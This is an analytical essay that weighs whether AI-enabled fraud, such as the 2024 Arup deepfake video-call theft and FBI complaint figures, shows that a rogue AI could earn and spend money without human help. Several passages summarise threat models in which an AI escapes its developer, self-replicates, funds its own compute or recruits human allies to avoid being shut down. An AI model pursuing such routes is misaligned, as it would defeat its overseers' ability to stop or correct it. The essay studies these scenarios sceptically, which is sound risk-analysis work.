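# AI-enabled fraud as evidence that an AI could acquire money and resources on its own

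## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI-enabled fraud is fraud run by people who use an AI tool at one or more stages. The tool may copy a relative's voice, put an executive's face on a video call or write the messages that draw a victim in. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) first reported such cases as a separate group in its figures for 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The best-known case is the 2024 theft from the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals staged a video call with faked colleagues.

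Some writers on AI risk read these frauds as a warning that an AI might take money for itself, since AI has helped to take money from people. An AI with its own money could rent the computers it runs on, and its sponsor could no longer shut it down just by stopping payment.

That inference moves from people stealing with the help of a program to a program that steals, keeps the proceeds and spends them itself. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and anyone else. Autonomous resource acquisition means that an AI obtains, keeps and uses money, computing power or services without a human partner. It is an open question how much evidence AI-enabled fraud provides about whether a rogue AI could do this.

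### The AI tools

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system trained on text to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first expose the model to a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. They then refine it, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. The finished model can write a plausible letter from a bank and reply to a customer who writes back with doubts, but on its own it only produces text and cannot send the letter.

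An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out multi-step tasks. A program gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model outputs an action, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the agent gets stuck. Autonomous resource acquisition would require an agent of some kind, but much AI-enabled fraud does not, because a person carries out the actions and decides what to do next.

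Deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered video, images or audio that imitate a real person. A voice clone is a deepfake of a particular person's speech, made from recordings of that person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many deepfake tools are free or cheap and need no technical expertise. The tools are also narrow. For example, software that makes a caller sound like someone's daughter does not choose which family to target or collect the money.

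### The frauds

In business email compromise, someone posing as an executive, colleague or supplier gets a firm to send a payment. The request traditionally came by email, which gave the fraud its name, but it can also come by phone or video call. The payment looks routine to the employee who makes it, and a single transfer can be very large. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses to this type of fraud for 2025.

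Impersonation frauds against individuals exploit either affection or trust in authority. A caller may pretend to be a relative in sudden trouble who needs money at once. AARP, the US organisation for older people, lists voice cloning in these "family in distress" calls among the AI-related scams that the FBI recorded. Other callers pose as tax officers, police or other government officials, and IC3 attributes $797.9 million to this type of fraud. Both types depend on haste, because a victim who hangs up and rings the real relative or office will usually discover the lie.

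In investment fraud, a seller persuades people to put money into something that does not exist or that the seller controls. It is the costliest type of fraud on the IC3 list, at $8.6 billion. Victims often encounter it on social media and may see a fake trading platform that promises high returns. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72 percent of the incidents involved cryptocurrency and describes many of these schemes as long-term cons.

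In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. IC3 lists losses of $929 million under a separate heading for confidence and romance fraud, but a romance-baiting complaint could plausibly fall under that heading or under investment fraud, so neither total measures losses from romance-baiting. Most of the labour is conversation, which is why this type of scam comes up so often in arguments about language models.

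### Where money enters accounts of rogue AI

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with only roughly human skills could be dangerous. Older accounts, such as the one he cites by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave a dangerous AI "cognitive superpowers" that included the rapid creation of vast wealth. Karnofsky's AIs could instead do paid work and use the income to buy or rent hardware, which would let them run more copies of themselves. They could also recruit human allies to rent property and servers in the allies' names. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could already run several hundred million copies for about a year each, and that the money they earned could raise that number to billions.

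More recent threat models include the same step on a smaller scale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, describes a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, labour and finance. In its hypothetical scenario, the agent copies itself to outside cloud servers, then pays for more from cryptocurrency accounts it has funded by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for finding them.

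*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines resource autonomy as an agent's ability to acquire, manage and spend enough to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor. This requires its expected revenue to at least cover its operating costs. An ordinary agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computing power and means of payment, and the sponsor can stop it by revoking a password. Qu and colleagues note that even a rich agent is easy to stop if it runs on a single rented server, because the hosting company can close the account however much money the agent has. They add that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions is still limited.

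The definition that later tests most often build on comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR. They call the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", and a system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether by "freelance work or cybercrime";
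- turn that income, or anything else of value that it holds, into extra computing power;
- copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its supporting software onto other machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had stolen or leaked the weights, when the AI would not need to break out. Their agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023, completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. Later systems have done much better. On self-replication tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models of summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Those tests were simplified,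 and the institute judged the models of that time unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In this literature, "resource acquisition" can mean gaining access to a computer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. It uses "resource acquisition" for the first milestone in its test, which is getting past the login of a target computer that the system has been given a route to. The system didn't earn or pay for anything, so the result bears on the third item of the 2023 definition but not on the first.

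Fraud is also only one possible source of income. The scenarios above feature freelance work, financial trading and rewards for reporting software flaws, most of which is lawful. A rogue AI might still support itself in one of those ways if the argument from fraud failed. Fraud attracts attention because the payments are large and already take place between people who never meet.

### The argument in six premises

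Set out in full, the inference from AI-enabled fraud to autonomous resource acquisition has six premises.

1. **The frauds happened and AI contributed.** Both parts need checking. A theft may be real while the deepfake in it is a guess by the victim or the press, and a tool that criminals used may have made little difference to the result.

2. **AI can itself win the trust that makes people pay.** The premise concerns what the system achieves in its own conversation or imitation. A model that drafts lines for a skilled fraudster, who then picks the good ones, gives it weaker support.

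3. **An AI could do the jobs that people now do in these frauds.** Somebody selects the victims, deals with unexpected questions and arranges the cash-out, which is the work of turning stolen funds into money that the thief can keep and spend. Cash-out often relies on money mules, people whose bank accounts receive and pass on stolen money.

4. **The skill required is ordinary.** If a common criminal's competence is enough, an AI needs no superpowers and the danger could arrive early. If the profitable frauds depend on rare talent or on years of criminal contacts, it arrives later.

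5. **Net yield would exceed running costs.** Gross yield is what victims lose. Net yield is what the thief keeps after failures, recoveries, fees and operating costs. The totals that IC3 publishes are losses, and so they are gross.

6. **Defences would not close the route.** Banks and exchanges carry out identity checks, known as KYC for "know your customer", to establish who a client is. They can also delay payments and freeze accounts, and they can tighten all of this once they notice a new kind of thief.

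The first premise describes past events, and the other five connect those events to the conclusion. The argument works only if all of them are true. Someone who gives each of the last five an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets only about 33 percent for all five together, even though each step seems likely.

Even all six would show only that an AI is able to acquire money and resources on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity. Fraud that people commit with AI is not evidence about propensity, because the people supplied the motive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly treats self-copying programs that people release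 on purpose as a separate threat model from agents that act on their own initiative.

The words "no human partner" also make the claim narrower than some of the scenarios used to support it. Karnofsky's AIs recruit allies, and Kinniment and colleagues mention AIs that pay people to commit crimes. An AI that hired a willing accomplice to open bank accounts would not meet the definition of autonomous resource acquisition used here. It might be nearly as dangerous, but it would depend on someone who could betray it, rob it or get caught.

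### Evidence about targets and evidence about the actor

Suppose that a man, without using AI, phones a stranger, claims to be her grandson and persuades her to send money. The call shows that a person will pay someone she has only heard over the phone. Now suppose that he uses a voice clone. The second call shows the same thing, and also that the clone was good enough for that listener on that line. A program did not find the victim, decide what to say when she hesitated, or collect the money in either case.

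Evidence about targets concerns what people and firms believe, which requests they check, and how readily they send money to strangers they meet only online. Evidence about the actor concerns what the AI did unaided. Evidence about targets is plentiful, and much of it doesn't depend on AI, since people committed fraud by letter and telephone long before language models existed. It supports the argument to some extent, because an AI would also have to work at a distance, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the third and fourth premises.

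The public record contains more evidence about the targets of fraud than about who or what carried it out, because IC3 works from complaints that people submit through its website, and victims can describe only what reached them. A woman who reports that the voice sounded like her grandson's cannot know whether a person or a program chose the words. Evidence about the actor has to come from seized equipment, the testimony of people who worked in the scam, AI companies' logs, or experiments in which researchers control which steps the AI performs. Incident counts are also weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement, and that embarrassment keeps some victims from reporting.

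### The likelihood ratio

A piece of evidence can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still do little to support it, because it fits the alternative just as well. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It states how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

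A person wakes up and wonders whether it rained overnight. Based on the season, she puts the chance at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. She looks out and sees that the pavement is wet. It would be wet 90 percent of the time after rain and 30 percent of the time without rain, because a cleaning lorry sometimes passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the old odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. She should now think rain much more likely than before, but still slightly less likely than not. If the lorry came so often that the pavement was also wet after 90 percent of dry nights, the ratio would be 1 and seeing a wet pavement should not change her estimate.

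The hypothesis is that an AI could obtain, keep and spend money with no human partner. An AI-enabled theft supports it to the extent that the theft would be more probable if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Criminals would adopt useful tools in either case, so the strength of the evidence depends on which steps the AI carried out by itself. A fraud that an AI ran alone, from the first message to spending the money, would prove the hypothesis, because it could not happen if the hypothesis were false.

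Many similar cases add less evidence than they appear to, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each observation adds separate information. Ten neighbours who infer rain from the same wet street, for example, have not made ten independent observations of rain.

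## The 2024 Arup video-call theft

In January 2024 Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm with about 18,500 employees, lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office sent the money to criminals after a video call in which every other participant was fake. How strongly the theft supports the premise that AI can itself win the trust that makes people pay depends on what the AI did during the call.

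### What happened

Hong Kong police announced the theft on 4 February 2024 without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*, the fraud began in mid-January with a message about a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK.

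Chen and Hu (2024) report in *Deep sham* that the employee had doubts but joined the online meeting anyway, and that his suspicions faded when he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* reports that four to six other people were on the call, some of whom resembled headquarters finance staff he recognised. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it abruptly.

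Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted the UK headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and by then the money was gone.

Arup has disclosed little about the theft. "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used," a spokesperson told Prakash (2024, *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*), and said the firm's internal systems were not compromised. Rob Greig, then Arup's chief information officer, said more in a World Economic Forum interview, *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said it was not a cyberattack in the purest sense, because nobody had broken into Arup's systems. In his view, people have always committed this kind of crime, and the technology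 helped someone impersonate somebody else.

Police have announced no arrests in the case. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, a December 2024 answer to a legislator's question about AI fraud, listed 27 arrests over a separate romance-baiting scam and none over Arup. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), a Czech article, reports that police have still not identified the culprits. Neither Arup nor the police have described recovering any of the money in their published statements. With no arrests, there is also no confession or seized computer to show how the criminals worked.

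### A recording, with no dialogue

The employee never had a conversation with the fakes, a detail many retellings omit. Baron Chan, the acting senior superintendent who presented the case, told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue or interaction with the victim. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quoted him as saying he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices.

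Tang Ping-keung, the city's Secretary for Security, repeated this in *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written answer to legislators in June 2024. He wrote that the police believed the criminals had made the meeting from public video clips and the voice of the executive they were impersonating. Because the meeting was a recording, "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". The fraudster ended the meeting under some pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

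The video was a recording, and its main weakness was that it could not answer questions. The staging hid this by giving the employee little reason to ask any. The employee only gave a brief self-introduction. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, explained in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that subordinates generally do not interrupt their superiors, and that scammers claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders.

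Other accounts describe or imply a live call. Lupa.cz wrote that the fake colleagues responded to the employee's questions. Holmes, a lawyer at the firm Stewarts, wrote of a participant who "was using deepfake technology" to resemble the chief financial officer. The World Economic Forum's introduction to the Greig interview describes the employee as "talking" to deepfakes, although Greig did not describe the call. None of these accounts attributes a live exchange to the police or to Arup. The pre-recorded version deserves more weight because it comes from the force that investigated the theft, and the government repeated it almost five months later.

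Reports differ on what material the criminals used to create the fake participants. RTHK reported that they used genuine past online conferences, while Hong Kong Free Press quoted Chan as saying the material came from YouTube. Recordings of internal meetings would suggest a leak, which would be hard to reconcile with Arup's statement about its systems. The Standard reported that the fake chief financial officer had also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video conference. Officials described the group meeting as a recording, but it is unclear whether the one-to-one calls were live.

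### What the AI did and what people did

The table separates the steps of the theft. Since nobody has identified the criminals, the last column is partly inference.

| Step | What is publicly known | Who or what probably did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The employee worked in finance and could authorise transfers | People |
| Writing the pretext | A message from a supposed chief financial officer about a secret transaction | People, possibly with help from a language model |
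| Making the faces and voices | Deepfakes built from existing footage and audio | AI, using material that people selected |
| Staging the call | A recording, a short self-introduction by the victim, an abrupt end | People |
| Giving the payment instructions | First in the recording, then by instant message | People, through a synthetic voice and then in writing |
| Opening the accounts | Five local bank accounts were ready to receive the money | People, perhaps using money mules |
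| Moving the money on | No public account | Probably people |

Faking the faces and voices was the only step that clearly required AI. The employee might never have paid without the video, since he distrusted the first message and his doubts faded during the call. But this rests on his own account, and after sending HK$200 million to criminals he had a reason to stress how convincing they were.

The case therefore supports the premise that the frauds happened and that AI contributed to them, but it offers much less support for the claim that AI can win trust by itself. Criminals decided whom the employee would trust and what the fake executive would tell him to do, and the software imitated the executive's face and voice. The employee could get responses only in the instant messages exchanged after the call. A chatbot could have written those messages, but there is no evidence that one did,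 and fraudsters had been writing similar messages for years.

### Thefts of similar size without generative AI

The size of the loss does not show that AI was necessary. Between 2013 and 2015, the Lithuanian Evaldas Rimasauskas and his accomplices took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook. They posed as a hardware supplier that both companies used and sent false invoices by email. They didn't have to imitate a face or a voice, because the companies expected to pay that supplier large sums.

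A closer parallel is a fraud that began in 2015, when fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. They asked wealthy people and organisations for secret help in paying ransoms for hostages, and on some video calls a man wore a silicone mask of the minister's face. The group took more than €50 million. As at Arup, the victims saw a figure of authority on a screen and heard that the matter was confidential, but the man in the mask could also answer questions, which the fakes at Arup could not.

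Hong Kong bank accounts had also received the proceeds of impersonation fraud long before the Arup theft. *Cyber Fraud*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a 2016 court case in which impostors got a unit of the oil-services company Halliburton to send nearly US$5 million to an account in the city. The money then went in tranches to several recipients. The Arup thieves needed no new technology to collect the money in the several local accounts they had ready.

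Organised email fraud can bring in similar totals, though usually from many victims. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* describes a business email compromise scheme that took more than $38 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* reports that US prosecutors accuse a Ghana-based group of taking more than $100 million through romance scams and business email compromise. Arup's loss stands out because one employee sent so much within about a week. But the Google and Facebook fraud took larger sums from only two victims, so even a very large loss from a single company is poor evidence of what AI added.

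### Attempts that failed

In May 2024 Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP, emailed colleagues to warn them that fraudsters had tried to use a clone of his voice. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes the email. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* reports that they set up a fake WhatsApp account and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and used voice cloning and edited YouTube footage. The attempt failed because an employee became suspicious.

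The attempt on WPP used methods similar to those at Arup, including a message purporting to be from a senior executive, a video meeting and imitations made from public footage. It failed, which shows that having these tools does not guarantee a payment. WPP's employee may have been more alert, or the fake may have been worse, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

Fraudsters telephoned a Ferrari executive using a clone of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice that reproduced his southern Italian accent. CIOL, relaying an account from the World Economic Forum, reports that the call ended after the executive asked a question that only Vigna could answer. The voice was apparently good enough, but the caller didn't know the answer. A human mimic would have had the same problem, so the failure is little evidence about whether an AI could have run the call.

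The silence at Arup mattered because a pre-recorded executive could not have answered a question like the one asked at Ferrari. After the theft, police advised people to ask questions during video meetings and to confirm payment requests through regular channels. The known failed attempts cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because most companies have little reason to announce an attempt that cost them nothing.

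### How far the case should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio compares the probability of a theft like Arup's under two hypotheses. The first is that the AI of early 2024 could deceive people interactively without human help. The second is that it could not, and only gave human fraudsters a better tool.

The figures here can only be illustrative. If AI only gave human criminals a better prop, the chance that some large firm would lose a lot of money to a recorded deepfake by early 2024 might have been 50 percent. If AI could also deceive people unaided, criminals would have had the same prop and perhaps more experience with AI tools, so the chance might have been 55 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1. Someone who began with a 20 percent credence that AI could deceive people unaided, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to about 22 percent.

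The ratio could also be less than 1. Criminals with an AI capable of conversation would have less reason to use a recording, keep the employee quiet and cut the meeting short. If that reduces the 55 percent to 40 percent, the ratio is 0.8 and the estimate falls from 20 to about 17 percent. Other figures are defensible, but a ratio far from 1 is hard to justify, because human fraudsters' use of a recording could explain every fact the police reported.

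Publicity also makes the case weaker evidence that AI could acquire money on its own. Kong reports in *Everyone looked real* that police highlighted the case because it was the first of its kind in Hong Kong and involved a large sum. Fraudsters around the world make many attempts, and the public hears about the most striking success. At least one attempt was fairly likely to succeed whether or not AI could do the work alone.

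A live call would not by itself change this result. Even if Lupa.cz is right that the fake colleagues answered questions, a criminal could have spoken the answers while software changed his face and voice. The ratio would rise steeply only if the software had chosen the words, because that would be very unlikely if AI could not deceive people interactively.

The case is more informative as evidence about targets. A video that could not reply to him, followed by text messages, persuaded a finance employee to send HK$200 million despite his doubts. An AI attempting the same theft would therefore not need to hold a convincing face-to-face conversation. It could generate a recording and handle the rest in writing, which language models do best. The AI would need less skill to deceive the employee, but it would still have to find a suitable one, imitate the right colleagues and have accounts that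 could receive the money.

### Cheaper fakes and later corporate frauds

A defender of the inference can accept all of this and reply that fakes have become easier and cheaper to make. The men who impersonated Le Drian needed a custom mask and a performer. After the Arup theft, Greig used open-source software to make a real-time deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes. He said the result "wasn't particularly convincing", but CIOL left that out and reported that convincing deepfakes take 45 minutes. Chan Chung-man of the Hong Kong Productivity Council told Chen and Hu that even amateurs could now make high-quality deepfakes easily and cheaply. Criminals can also buy the tools. The Record reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had found more than 10 sellers of deepfake software on Telegram who catered to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

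On this view, the Arup theft matters as part of a trend. Impersonating an executive on video once took rare skill, and now a program does most of it. If other parts of the fraud are automated too, an AI agent could eventually carry them all out in sequence, using open-source deepfake software as people do. This argument is stronger than the case alone because it does not require an AI to have acted by itself in 2024. It still assumes that the other parts will be automated, and the later frauds give some indication of whether that has happened.

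The next Hong Kong case followed the same pattern. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company sent nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost 30 minutes with a fake chief financial officer. According to the Hong Kong Government, police believed that the criminal had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played them at the meeting.

A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 involved more roles, including a supposed lawyer who telephoned the victim, stressed confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The victim then joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of his chief executive and others, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670,000 in a scam* (2025). He sent more than US$499,000 to a money mule account, and most of it was moved to Hong Kong. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered about the full amount.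 The statement attributes the faces on the call to deepfake technology, but the false lawyer gave the victim instructions before and after the call.

The largest known loss of this kind involved a phone call rather than a video call. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. He then received a call in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm. Molesini asked the finance department to make the payments, and the bank sent about €95 million abroad, roughly four times the Arup loss. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, relaying a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is still missing. A phone call of this kind would normally require some replies, so this case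 is more likely than Arup to have involved an interactive fake. The article does not establish whether a person was speaking through the clone.

In an indictment unsealed in November 2026, US prosecutors accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan, Guy Sheetrit and others of stealing about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The group allegedly looked for accounting employees who could approve large transfers, messaged them in the chief executive's name, and then arranged phone or video calls. AI copied the executive's voice and sometimes the image, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). The fake executive then passed the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave the payment details.

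Prosecutors say Soall's main role was to impersonate UK lawyers. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), he kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the money through bank accounts in several countries and then through cryptocurrency, and Hazan boasted of having laundered money since 1994. All three are presumed innocent, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny that he was involved. The six successful thefts that prosecutors list total about $32 million, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*. At a New York investment bank, an employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it.

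If the allegations are true, cheap deepfakes let this group imitate executives at many companies, which supports the reply about cost. People still did the laundering and at least some of the talking. But Soall's scripted performance as a lawyer does not show that an AI would have failed in the role. The employees had never met the lawyers, so he did not need a cloned voice.

Live face-swapping also leaves open whether a person or an AI chooses the words. The software transfers a speaker's expressions onto another person's face as they talk. A criminal can use it to answer questions, so the fraud no longer depends on the silence that kept the Arup recording from being exposed. This is a technical advance, but the ratio for unaided deception stays close to 1 as long as a person supplies the answers.

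The public accounts of the Singapore, Fideuram and US cases do not settle that point, and the US indictment does not identify the AI tools. A trial might resolve both questions. US authorities have had all three defendants in that case arrested overseas and are seeking their extradition, so investigators may obtain the kind of evidence about the callers and their software that they never obtained in the Arup case.

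## How much reported fraud can be attributed to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, records 22,364 AI-related complaints, or 2.2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints that IC3 received in 2025. Losses in the AI-related complaints were about $893 million, or 4.3 percent of the $20.877 billion total.

Losses "attributed to AI" could mean losses in complaints that mention AI, losses in frauds where criminals used AI, or losses that would not have happened without AI. IC3 measures the first, but the argument about rogue AI depends on evidence that AI affected the frauds, because its first premise is that AI contributed to them.

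### What the FBI counted

IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add a label for the tool or medium involved. The label "AI Related" means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which normally comes from the person who files the complaint. IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss, but the label's definition does not require them to establish that anyone used AI.

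A definition this broad can include frauds that mention AI only to attract victims. If a man loses his savings to a fake fund that claims to trade with an AI system, his complaint refers to AI even if a person wrote every message he received and no such system existed. The label also covers complaints that are not about fraud in the ordinary sense, including 763 about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence. Copyright and counterfeiting has the largest AI share of losses of any crime type, at 38 percent, but a complainant in that category might only be objecting that an AI system had copied their work.

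The table shows the crime types that matter most for the argument. The last column is the share of each type's losses that came from complaints referring to AI.

| Crime type | Complaints referring to AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
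| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. The impersonation frauds that get most of the publicity account for much less. Victims attributed a little over $5 million to "family in distress" calls, and business email compromise involving AI cost about $30 million, slightly more than Arup alone lost.

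The average complaint that refers to AI involves a loss of about $39,900, against $20,700 for all complaints. Most of that gap could come from the mix of crimes, rather than from AI making each fraud more costly. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 19 percent of the AI complaints but 7 percent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are much closer, at about $145,000 for the AI complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. In romance fraud and tech-support fraud, the AI complaints have lower average losses than the rest.

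The figures are also less exact than they look. The crime types listed in the AI section add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and about $95 million unassigned. Losses in complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency are $658.7 million in the AI section but $741.6 million in the cryptocurrency section.

Some news coverage made the numbers sound more certain than the FBI did. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes AI as "costing Americans nearly $893 million", and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million in investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud. The FBI wrote of a "reported AI-nexus" and did not confirm that AI was involved in those losses.

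However, the FBI made a doubtful inference of its own when it compared the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concluded that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not show it, because it would look the same if people had carried out most investment fraud without AI.

### Errors in both directions

Victims are unlikely to notice some of the most useful things AI can do for a criminal. If a fraudster uses a language model to translate messages into fluent English, the victim sees only ordinary writing and has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. A good voice clone can also go unreported if the victim never learns that the voice was cloned. Missing these cases makes the total for AI-enabled fraud too low.

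Other victims may blame AI for something a person did. Callers pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning existed, and a bad line and a crying voice were often enough to convince the victim. Someone who has read about voice cloning may now report the same kind of call as a clone.

One of the best-known early cases has this weakness. In March 2019 the chief executive of a UK energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The executive paid, and the caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the firm. When the caller rang a third time to ask for more money, the executive refused because he had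 noticed that the reimbursement had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number.

The claim that the criminals used AI comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, told The Wall Street Journal that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed the criminals had used commercial voice software. He had recorded his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that a voice clone was possible, but it doesn't show that the caller used one.

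Nobody recorded the call, and the insurer did not know which software the criminals had used, according to the NZ Herald. The police closed their investigation, and Kirsch said investigators had identified no suspects. The caller could also have been a person imitating a German accent. The men who impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian had already shown that human mimicry can work on wealthy and experienced people. Researchers at the security company Symantec gave some support to the insurer's account. They said they knew of at least three cases in which criminals had mimicked executives' voices to swindle companies, though they did not name the companies. A voice clone is plausible in the energy-firm case, but a careful count should list it as suspected AI fraud.

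Both kinds of error affect the FBI's total:

losses in frauds that used AI = (labelled losses × share that really involved AI) + (unlabelled losses × share that involved AI)

Losses labelled as involving AI total $893 million, and unlabelled losses total about $20 billion. Nobody has measured what share of either actually involved AI. If half of the labelled losses and 1 percent of the unlabelled losses did, the true total would be about $650 million. If the shares were 90 percent and 10 percent, it would be about $2.8 billion.

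SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of losses from fraud that actually used AI, although the definition doesn't guarantee it, since false reports could inflate the figure. If AI played a part in just 4.5 percent of the unlabelled losses, the true total would exceed $893 million even if every labelled complaint were mistaken. Language models are cheap and widely available, so the actual share seems likely to be higher than that.

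### The Chainalysis comparison

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published figures that seem to measure the effect of AI more directly. Many cryptocurrency transactions appear on a blockchain, which is a public ledger. Chainalysis identifies addresses there that belong to scams and traces the money going in and out of them. Some scams pay vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. These vendors are mostly Chinese-language sellers on the messaging service Telegram.

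Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, presented the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026). Scams with visible payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without them. The scams with these payments also had higher median daily revenue ($4,838 compared with $518) and received more transfers per day on average (35.1 compared with 3.89).

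The two groups probably differ in more than their use of AI, in which case these figures don't measure the effect of AI alone. A large operation has more money to spend on tools, more staff to use them, and is more likely to know the vendors already. It also makes more payments, so Chainalysis is more likely to find one that went to an AI vendor.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose that AI tools have no effect on revenue. Out of 1,000 scam operations, 100 are large and earn $5 million each, and 900 are small and earn $250,000 each. Sixty percent of the large operations and 5 percent of the small ones buy AI tools.

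| | Large operations | Small operations | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy AI tools | 60 | 45 | $2.96 million |
| Do not buy AI tools | 40 | 855 | $0.46 million |

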